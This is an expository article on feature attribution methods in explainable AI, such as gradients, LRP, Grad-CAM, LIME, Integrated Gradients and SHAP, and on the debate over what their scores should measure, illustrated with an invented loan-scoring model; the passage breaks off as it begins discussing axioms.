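# Feature Attribution Without a Defined Target: What Counts as Correct, and How Attributions Are Evaluated

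## What feature attribution methods compute

Feature attribution explains a machine learning model's output by giving each input feature a score for how much it mattered. It is part of explainable AI, which tries to make complex models understandable to people. The scores usually appear as a heat map over an image, or as a bar chart or ranked list for tabular data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), researchers have proposed dozens of methods over the past decade. Many of the methods' designers specified a procedure without saying what quantity the scores should equal, so this section introduces the methods by what they do.

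An attribution method takes a model $f$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features, and returns a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one score per feature. The output $f(x)$ is a single number, so for a classifier, which has one output per class, the user first picks the class to explain. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) takes $f(x)$ to be the raw score for that class, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) also uses raw scores, because a class's probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall.

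Two cases will serve throughout. In the first, an invented one, a lender scores loan applications with

$$f = 0.04 \cdot \text{income} - 0.10 \cdot \text{debt} - 0.5 \cdot \text{late payments},$$

with money in thousands, and approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and two late payments gets $2.0 - 2.0 - 1.0 = -1.0$, a refusal. The average applicant has an income of 60, a debt of 10 and one late payment, and scores 0.9. The other case is a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Their network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and sorts it into one of 1,000 classes.

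A local attribution explains one output, such as this applicant's refusal. A global attribution describes which features matter to the model over a whole dataset. The two can differ, since a feature that matters for most applicants may have no bearing on this one. Global scores are often computed by pooling local ones. For example, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) scores the global importance of word $j$ as $\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$, where $W_{ij}$ is the word's local score in document $i$. Gevaert and colleagues distinguish both kinds of attribution from attempts to measure how informative a feature is in the data, regardless of how any particular model uses it. The methods below are all local and concern a particular model.

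Scores can also be signed, which distinguishes evidence for the output from evidence against it, or unsigned, which gives only a magnitude. From unsigned scores, the refused applicant could learn that income mattered a good deal, but not whether it counted for or against the refusal.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ moves slightly from its present value. In the loan model, the derivatives are the weights 0.04, −0.10 and −0.5, which are the same for every applicant. They depend on the features' units, so if the lender recorded debt in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the derivative for debt would be a thousand times smaller.

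For a deep network the derivatives vary from input to input. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near one image by a linear function, whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies derivatives during training, finds all of them in a single backward pass. Each pixel has three colour channels and therefore three derivatives, so they kept the largest in absolute value:

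$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|.$$

The result is an unsigned map, commonly called a saliency map. A small change to a bright pixel would move the class score a lot.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, $\phi_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. In a linear model this is the weight times the value, which people have long inspected to see where a prediction came from. For the refused applicant it gives 2.0 for income, −2.0 for debt and −1.0 for late payments. The scores no longer depend on the features' units, and here they add up to the output of −1.0 because the model is linear and has no constant term.

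### Altered backward passes

Some methods run backwards through a network as backpropagation does but change the rule for what passes through each layer. The changes in guided backpropagation concern the ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Let $R$ be the signal that reaches the unit from the layer above on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation lets $R$ through wherever $z > 0$. The "deconvnet" of Zeiler and Fergus, an earlier visualization technique, lets it through wherever $R > 0$ and ignores $z$. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, imposes both conditions:

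$$R_{\text{below}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0].$$

Guided backpropagation blocks the signal from any unit that would lower the activation under study. "Striving for Simplicity" introduced the method to produce sharp pictures of what excites a given neuron, and noted that the result is not a true gradient.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not start from derivatives. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output $f(x)$ as a quantity of "relevance" and hand it down layer by layer so that every layer's total stays equal to $f(x)$. Suppose neuron $k$ holds relevance $R_k$, and neuron $i$ in the layer below has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to it. Then $k$ passes down to $i$ the share

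$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

and $i$'s own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. If $k$ holds relevance 2 and took in 3 from one neuron and −1 from another, the first receives 3 and the second −1. The scores that reach the pixels are signed. Applied to the loan model, which has only one layer, the rule returns 2.0, −2.0 and −1.0, exactly gradient times input.

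The formula breaks down when the denominator approaches zero, so a common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes an application to tissue images that uses the ε-rule in the last layers and a different rule in the convolutional layers, and colors evidence for a class red and evidence against it blue. Such combinations still count as LRP because Bach and colleagues defined the method by its constraints and allowed different algorithms, with different results, to meet them. DeepLIFT, a closely related method, propagates the difference between each neuron's activation and its activation on a neutral reference input.

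### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images when these methods appeared, build up a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the picture each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, attribute the output to positions on the last of these grids. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ the number of cells in it, and $y^c$ the raw score for class $c$. The method averages the gradient over the map to get a weight for it, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

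$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right).$$

For the VGG network, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel block of a 224-pixel image. Grad-CAM then smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Because of the final ReLU, the map shows only evidence for the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map highlights the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation gives a finer-grained version, Guided Grad-CAM.

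### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion leaves the inside of the model alone. It covers part of the input, runs the model again, and scores the part by the drop in output:

$$\phi_S = f(x) - f(x \text{ with part } S \text{ replaced}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a dog with a ball and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and with the ball still in view the network predicted "tennis ball" instead.

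The grey square is a baseline, a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) that stands for a feature being absent. Tabular data also needs a baseline, because the model cannot score a loan application with no income figure. With the average applicant as baseline, replacing the debt of 20 with 10 raises the score from −1.0 to 0.0, so debt gets an attribution of −1.0. Income gets −0.4 and late payments −0.5. Income's attribution is negative here because the applicant's income of 50 is compared with the average of 60. It was positive under gradient times input, which in effect compares 50 with an income of zero.

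LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, first describes the input as a list of components that are either present or absent. For a text, the components are words. For an image, they are "super-pixels", which are contiguous patches of similar colour. LIME then repeatedly removes many components at once, chosen at random, and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs.

1. Draw random subsets of the components. For each subset $z'$, build the corresponding real input $z$ by deleting the absent words or greying out the absent patches.
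2. Run the model on each $z$ to get $f(z)$.
3. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as local.
4. Choose at most $K$ components and fit a linear function $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that minimizes $\sum \pi_x(z) \, (f(z) - g(z'))^2$.

The fitted coefficients $w$ are the signed scores. Ribeiro and colleagues used $K = 10$ for their image example. Explaining a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Explaining one from Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

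### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes the model only at $x$ itself, where the output may have levelled off. Integrated Gradients collects gradients all along the way from a baseline $x'$ to $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take the straight line between the two points and define

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

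Suppose another lender's model awards 0.04 points per thousand of income up to 40 thousand and nothing beyond. For an applicant who earns 80 thousand, the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. From a baseline of zero income, the gradient is 0.04 for the first half of the path and zero for the rest, so Integrated Gradients gives $80 \times 0.04 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.6$, which equals the total points the model awards for the applicant's income.

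The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. It matters most when the output's numeric value is used directly, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that sets insurance premiums from people's credit features. In practice, a sum over equally spaced points approximates the integral. They found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent of the integral, and advised users to check that the scores add up to approximately $f(x) - f(x')$ and to add points if they don't. Their usual baselines were a black image for pictures and an all-zero word vector for text.

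### SHAP

SHAP borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, the Shapley value. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. To apply the rule one needs a value function $v(S)$, which says what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, the score of feature $i$ is its average marginal contribution:

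$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

The fraction is the probability that, if the features arrived in random order, exactly those in $S$ would come before $i$.

Suppose the first lender adds a rule that subtracts 0.6 points from anyone with a debt above 15 and more than one late payment. The refused applicant now scores −1.6, and the average applicant still scores 0.9. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the features outside $S$ take the average applicant's values. If debt is added to $S$ before late payments, it changes the score by −1.0. If it is added afterwards, it also triggers the penalty and changes the score by −1.6. Each case occurs in half of the orderings, so debt gets −1.3. By the same reasoning, late payments get −0.8 and income gets −0.4. The total is −2.5, which equals the gap between the two applicants.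 Occlusion would count the full penalty under both debt and late payments, for a total of −3.1. Integrated Gradients would miss the penalty because it is a sudden jump, with no gradient on either side; the method's completeness holds only for continuous functions.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $v(S)$ as the conditional expectation $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the model's average output over inputs that share the known values. This is hard to estimate, so the usual shortcut is to fill in the absent features from background data as though they were independent of the known ones. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the shortcut gives the attributions $\phi_i = w_i (x_i - E[x_i])$. For the lender's original formula, these are again −0.4, −1.0 and −0.5.

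The sum runs over every subset, which for 20 features means about a million of them. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose approximation, gets the same scores from a regression much like LIME's but with different weights. A subset of size $s$ gets weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s} \, s \, (d-s)}.$$

With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. These weights are equally high for nearly empty and nearly full subsets, whereas LIME gives the most weight to subsets close to the full input. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it is fitted to all subsets, but in practice users fit it to a sample of them. For models built from decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

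### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | What the user chooses | Typical cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input | Gradients | Nothing further | One backward pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Every ReLU layer | Nothing further | One backward pass |
| LRP | All weights and activations | A propagation rule for each layer | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer and its gradients | The layer | One partial backward pass |
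| Occlusion | Outputs only | Size and filling of the patch | One run per position |
| LIME | Outputs only | Components, sampling scheme, σ, K | Thousands of runs |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Baseline, number of steps | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Value function, background data, number of subsets | Up to $2^d$ subsets |

An outsider who can only send queries to a company's model can therefore use only occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The lender's own engineers could use any method that suits the type of model, though Grad-CAM does not apply to tabular data.

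### What people use the scores for

Much of the early interest in feature attribution came from people checking their own models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. Such a cue is spurious because it predicts the label in this dataset but would fail elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a flawed classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. LIME's explanation of a misclassified husky highlighted the snow.

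Attributions can also reveal engineering faults. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours had identical attributions in a chemistry network, and traced this to a design that did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features.

Scientists and doctors hope to learn about the world from the patterns a model has found. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Integrated Gradients highlighted small spots that looked like lesions, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that specialists could use such maps when deciding borderline cases. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* uses LRP to study how people walk.

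The refused applicant wants advice on what to change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assigns that task to counterfactual explanation, which looks for small changes to the input that would alter the prediction. People also read attributions for this purpose. Under the lender's original formula, the applicant can work out what to repay directly from the gradient. Each thousand of debt repaid adds 0.1 to the score, so repaying 10 thousand brings it to the threshold. With the extra penalty in place, repaying 5 thousand adds 1.1 points, but the applicant would expect 0.5 from the gradient alone.

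## Why a heuristic attribution has no defined target

A pollster might estimate the average income in a city by interviewing a thousand residents and averaging their answers. The sample average is an estimator, a procedure for approximating a quantity that exists whether or not anyone estimates it. The pollster's figure can therefore be wrong, and the pollster can calculate a margin of error for it.

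Some statisticians treat the importance of variables in the same way. *A unified approach for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) objects that most work describes a feature's importance within one prediction algorithm, which may mislead about how much the feature could contribute to prediction in general. The alternative starts from the population. Let $R(f)$ be the expected error of a prediction rule $f$ over the whole population, $f_0$ the best possible rule that uses every feature, and $f_{0,-s}$ the best possible rule that does without feature $s$. The importance of $s$, in the notation of Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, is

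$$\theta_s = R(f_{0,-s}) - R(f_0).$$

Suppose the best possible forecast of whether borrowers repay has an expected squared error of 0.10, and the best forecast that ignores debt has an error of 0.13. The importance of debt is then the difference, 0.03. Nobody knows either forecast exactly, so researchers approximate both from data and put a confidence interval around the difference. The interval is meaningful because 0.03 is a fact about borrowers that an algorithm can estimate well or badly.

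An attribution's target property is the quantity or fact it should report. Many attribution methods are heuristic, meaning that their designers specified a procedure but no target property. Guided backpropagation, for instance, is a rule about which signals to block on the way back through a network. Its designers named no quantity that the pixel scores approximate, so the error in a score is undefined.

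### The circularity argument

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that this way of proceeding is circular, because the method ends up defining the problem it solves. Their example is LIME. Suppose LIME gives the word "Posting" the highest score in a newsgroup message. Checking whether "Posting" really was the most important word requires a definition of importance. If the only definition is "whatever gets a high score from LIME", the check compares LIME with itself and cannot fail. Running a second heuristic method doesn't help much, since there is no more reason to treat its scores as correct.

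LIME's target is partly defined. LIME minimizes an explicit loss, so its coefficients have a mathematical definition, and one can test whether 5,000 samples are enough to approximate them. Ribeiro and colleagues also stated an aim, "local fidelity", meaning that an explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input, but this doesn't determine the scores until someone specifies how near. They also ran one test in which the correct answer was known independently of LIME. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one product review, took those words as the correct set, and found that LIME recovered over 90 per cent of them on average. That set doesn't determine the size or sign of any score, and the test works only for models simple enough to read.

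In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make this last point about free parameters in general. A LIME user has to choose a neighbourhood, but the method's description doesn't specify what aspect of the explanation that choice should control, so a wrong setting is hard to recognize. In their survey of practitioners, about a quarter said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters.

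### One function, several correct answers

A very small function is enough to show what goes wrong without a target. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\, 1)$$

at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as baseline. One can read it as a lender's rule that a loan needs a guarantor. Each input is 1 if that guarantor has signed, and the output is 1 if the loan goes through. Here both have signed, though one would have been enough.

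At (1, 1) the sum is 2, above the cap, so a slight change in either input leaves the output at 1 and both derivatives are zero. Removing one guarantor also leaves the output unchanged, since $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$.

Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ the output is $\min(2\alpha, 1)$, so each derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and each input gets 0.5. The Shapley values are also 0.5, because the guarantor added first raises the output from 0 to 1, the other adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orderings. Another method is to add a single guarantor to the baseline. Since $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 1$, each gets a score of 1.

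| Procedure | Scores | A question with this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | How fast does the output change as one input moves slightly? |
| Remove one feature | (0, 0) | How far would the output fall if this guarantor withdrew? |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | How much of the rise comes through each input if both grow in step? |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | What does this guarantor add on average, if they sign in random order? |
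| Add one feature alone | (1, 1) | What would this guarantor add if nobody else had signed? |

Every row is correct. The right value is zero for a guarantor who wants to know whether the loan would still go ahead if she withdrew, and one for a lender who wants to know whether her signature alone would be enough. The rows conflict only if they are all supposed to measure a single quantity called importance.

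In the DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network that computes this same function to show a defect in older methods. They wrote that perturbation and gradient methods "fail to model saturation" and may underestimate the importance of features whose contribution has levelled off. This criticism is fair if the scores should divide up the output, but not if they should measure derivatives or the effect of removing a feature, because both are zero here.

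The agreement between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values is also specific to this function. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (3, 2), with a baseline of zero, the output is 2. The output is 0 if either input stays at its baseline, so the Shapley values are (1, 1). On the straight path the second input is the smaller, so the gradient with respect to the first is zero and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 2). DeepLIFT's basic rule for nonlinear units also gives (0, 2), which Shrikumar and colleagues considered misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum. They described DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values and added a second rule to improve the approximation. If Shapley values are the target, (0, 2) is an error that one can measure and try to reduce, even though it is exactly correct as the path integral.

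LIME's answer for the guarantor rule depends on the width $\sigma$ of its neighbourhood. With Euclidean distance, an intercept in the linear fit, and each of the four subsets counted once, the coefficient of each guarantor works out as

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1/\sigma^2}}.$$

A width of 0.5 gives an attribution of 0.02, a width of 1 gives 0.27, and a width of 3 gives 0.47. The attribution approaches the removal effect of 0 in very narrow neighbourhoods and 0.5 in very wide ones. Without the intercept, it ranges from 0.5 to 0.67. There is no obvious question a guarantor might have for which 0.27 is the answer.

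Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat an attribution as a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. A statistic has an interpretation, they argue, only if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear. No one can strictly prove such a link, because the intuitive concept is informal, but there are two good ways to argue for one. The first is to show that independent attempts to formalize the concept are equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. The second is to list properties that any formalization must have and show that only one candidate has them all. In their view, feature attribution lacks the first kind of support, because attempts to formalize "which features are important for the prediction?" have produced methods that disagree.

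The methods in the table disagree even though each has an interpretation, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a method lacks one. It does show that "importance" is too loose to be the concept that all the methods formalize. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can fix this problem. Nobody benchmarks the mean against the median on representative datasets, because people know what each measures and choose accordingly.

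### What a stated objective looks like

Counterfactual explanations are the usual example of doing it the other way round, and both Moshkovitz and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues cite them. The objective is to find the nearest input that gets a different decision:

$$\min_z \; \lVert z - x \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{decision}(z) \neq \text{decision}(x).$$

Under the lender's original formula, the refused loan applicant has a score of −1.0. If only the debt can change, the counterfactual is to repay slightly more than 10 thousand. This advice would be wrong if the applicant repaid that sum and was still refused, or if a smaller repayment would have been enough. Anyone who can query the model can check both conditions.

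The user still has to choose a distance, and the counterfactual depends on that choice. But here the choice has a meaning, because the distance defines which changes count as large. A poor choice is also easy to notice. If one unit of every feature counts the same, the nearest counterfactual that gets this applicant approved has no late payments and slightly less debt, but nobody can undo a late payment. Moshkovitz and colleagues use age to make the same point, that a counterfactual can describe the model perfectly and still be useless. A stated objective lets us check an explanation, but the objective may not suit the person asking.

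### The candidate targets

The literature contains at least six proposals for what an attribution's target could be. The table applies each one to the refused applicant's debt, using the version of the lender's model with the extra penalty for high debt combined with late payments. That applicant scores −1.6, compared with 0.9 for the average applicant.

| Target | Question about the debt | Answer |
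|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | How does the score respond to a slightly higher debt? | −0.1 per thousand |
| Effect of removal | How much lower is the score than it would be with average debt? | −1.6 |
| Share of the output | How much of the gap of −2.5 belongs to the debt? | −1.3 |
| Statistical association | Do people with more debt repay less often? | Needs repayment records |
| Causal effect in the world | Would lowering this person's debt make repayment likelier? | Needs an experiment or a causal model |
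| Agreement with human reasons | Would a good loan officer cite the debt? | Needs loan officers |

Local sensitivity is the easiest to define, because it is a derivative and needs no baseline. It is also the narrowest, because it covers only small changes to the input, and here it misses the penalty.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, adopt the effect of removal as ground truth, the known correct attribution for a given model and input. They define the true importance of a component as the model's output minus its output with that component removed. Removal from real data tends to leave artifacts or produce unusual inputs, so they build synthetic data from which they can remove components cleanly. For the guarantor rule, this ground truth would be (0, 0), and Shapley values of 0.5 would count as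 mistakes.

Reading "attribution" as a share of the output takes more decisions than the other two readings, though it sounds the most natural. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that attribution methods make, often without stating them: what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to follow between them, which neighbourhood counts as local, and what quantity to pass down through a network. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. The share of −1.3, for example, depends on comparing this applicant with the average one and on averaging over orderings. Changing either one changes the question, so the two numbers may differ without either being wrong.

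The case for statistical association starts from how people read attributions. A doctor who sees a highlighted symptom will probably assume that it has something to do with the disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should be called important only if it is statistically dependent on the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) turns this into a tentative definition, and Haufe and colleagues use it as a formal test called the "statistical association property", which requires that any feature with a non-zero score not be independent of the outcome. Methods can fail this test because a model can make good use of a feature that is unrelated to the outcome, called a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in another feature.

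Association is not a full target, however. Haufe and colleagues themselves call the property necessary but not sufficient, and it doesn't specify how large a score should be. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that looking at features one at a time is not enough. For example, if the outcome is whether two fair coins match, each coin on its own is independent of the outcome. The property would therefore require a score of zero for both coins, even though together they determine the outcome.

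Some researchers also want explanations to identify causes. *Position* (2026), which calls explainable AI "causality in disguise", argues that the target of an explanation is reality itself and that methods need causal assumptions to be reliable. Removing a feature already measures a causal effect in a sense, since it changes the input and records what happens to the output, but that is only an effect on the model. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a medical condition that causes a symptom. Changing the symptom changes the model's prediction but may leave the condition as it was. Patients care about effects in the world, which are much harder to determine. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on algorithmic recourse, the problem of finding the smallest actions that would reverse a decision. Their formal statement of the problem let them show that solving it generally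 requires complete knowledge of the causal structure behind the data, which observational data alone cannot supply. A heuristic method would have returned numbers even without that knowledge, whereas Karimi and colleagues went on to look for methods that work with partial knowledge.

The last candidate is agreement with human reasons, which this literature calls plausibility. An attribution is plausible if it looks right to a person. Bordt and colleagues describe a related idea as the main rival to their own view, namely that a model's explanation should resemble the one a person gives for their own behaviour, by stating the factors that bore on the decision. They think the resemblance is superficial. Haufe and colleagues add that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern that experts don't yet know. Plausibility is also a poor target for anyone looking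 for a model's faults. LIME's picture of the misclassified husky was useful because it highlighted snow, which people wouldn't give as a reason for seeing a wolf.

Different people need different targets from this list. In Haufe and colleagues' examples, a regulator wants to know whether race or sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician wants to rule out features without biological relevance, and a developer wants to find unused features and drop them. Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions. The developer's question is about the model alone, while the other two also depend on the process that generated the data.

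### Truth about the model and truth about the data

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two notions of ground truth. The first is the set of features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. The second is the set of features that actually influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned a spurious cue. They choose the second, and say that most evaluation frameworks do too. The wolf classifier relies on snow, but the animal determines the correct label, so an attribution that highlights the animal's face would be right under the first notion and wrong under the second.

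The distinction matters even within a single method. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) traces a dispute about the value function used for Shapley values to it. The observational version is the conditional expectation that Lundberg and Lee defined, in which a known feature also carries information about the unknown ones. The interventional version is the usual shortcut, which fills in the unknown features independently of the known ones.

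Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The interventional Shapley values are (1, 0), which matches the model's formula. Observational Shapley values use the correlation, so knowing only that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. The contribution of $x_2$ is therefore 0.8 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.6, 0.4), so $x_2$ receives 40 per cent of the attribution even though the model ignores it.

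Chen and colleagues showed the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no importance, while observational values gave it some because it correlates with features the model uses. The observational result looks like a plain mistake to someone debugging the model, but it could be a useful warning to someone who worries that a model relies on a stand-in for a sensitive attribute its designers left out. Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation analyses would also reveal such a stand-in.

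They argued that the choice should depend on the application, and tested one case of each kind. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much setting the feature to its average changes the log odds. The experiment illustrates what interventional values measure, but it is weak evidence that they are better more generally.

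In the other case, which was biological, Chen and colleagues used real gene expression measurements from patients with leukaemia to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to put weight on one feature from a correlated group and little or none on the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 true genes than interventional values did at every position in the ranking, because they spread credit to genes that the lasso had left out. Switching to the elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, brought a similar benefit even with interventional values. So a biologist who wants to learn about the data can change either the attribution method or the model. Either way, the scores are evidence about which genes to test next, since correlation also spreads credit to genes that have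 no effect on the response.

For global importance, the size of the gap between the two truths has an exact expression. Zhao and Williamson call importance in a fitted model extrinsic and importance in the population intrinsic. Let $f_n$ and $f_{n,-s}$ be the fitted rules with and without feature $s$. With squared error,

$$\text{extrinsic} - \text{intrinsic} = \lVert f_{n,-s} - f_{0,-s} \rVert^2 - \lVert f_n - f_0 \rVert^2,$$

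where each term is the average squared distance between a fitted rule and the ideal one. If the fitted rule without debt is a poor approximation and the full one is good, the fitted models exaggerate the importance of debt. If the full rule is the worse of the two, they understate it. When both rules approach their ideals fast enough as data accumulate, the two kinds of importance converge, and so do the confidence intervals. In simulations, the estimates agreed best when the type of model suited the data. In an analysis of which features of HIV predict resistance to an antibody, both put the same three groups of features among their highest-ranked.

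The formula is about average predictive performance and doesn't apply to the score of one applicant. But because both targets are stated, Zhao and Williamson could say how far apart they are and when the difference vanishes, which nobody can do for two heuristic methods.

### Can methods come before foundations?

The obvious objection is that methods are often useful before anyone can say properly what they do. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who want the field to put foundations first, discuss several versions of it. Existing methods may be so flawed that building theory around them would waste effort. Quick empirical work may help practitioners now, while foundations take years. In machine learning, practice has usually come before theory, as in deep learning, where researchers found the architectures and training algorithms first and are still working out the theory. Perhaps a consensus on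 what attributions should measure will emerge from building and using them. Most of the practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey said that explanation methods had helped them.

They reply to the first version that foundations can also mean clear goals and evaluations for future methods, not only theorems about existing ones. They reply to the comparison with deep learning that its methods were measurably useful from the start. Everyone could see predictive performance improve and benchmarks converge. They write that explanation research lacks "a clear empirical signal of progress", so more ad hoc methods will probably add to the confusion. Srinivas, one of the paper's lead authors, gives ImageNet, the image classification contest, as an example of such a signal in his essay about the paper, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026). People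 agreed that progress on ImageNet was progress in computer vision.

This reply seems right. Deep learning had a defined target even though it lacked a theory of why its networks succeeded. Each photograph in ImageNet came with a label, so engineers could do without the theory and count how often a network predicted the label correctly. Attribution research lacks both the theory and the labels.

The objection still has some force. DeepLIFT began as a set of propagation rules, and Lundberg and Lee later linked it to Shapley values, which gave it something to approximate. A target can therefore be defined after the method. Writing down a target also doesn't guarantee that it is the right one. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that no formal proof can show that a formal definition captures what a regulator or a patient wanted to know, and they recommend working it out with those people. Moshkovitz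 and colleagues ask that authors who develop methods, which they don't ask anyone to stop doing, say what a method is meant to explain and to whom. Only 11 per cent of the explainability papers in their survey did this with a formal definition.

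## What axioms settle and what they leave open

A designer who cannot say what quantity attribution scores should equal may still know what properties good scores should have. Sundararajan and colleagues developed Integrated Gradients from such properties because they had stopped trusting experiments to evaluate attributions. When an attribution looks wrong in a test that alters the image, the cause may be the unnatural image, a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method, and they could not think of a test that distinguished these causes. They instead wrote down axioms, properties that every attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them. Game theorists and economists had long used axioms to divide shared costs, and many theorems about attribution are adapted from their work.

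### The axioms

Completeness, the requirement that scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, is called efficiency in game theory. Occlusion violates it in the loan example with the extra penalty.

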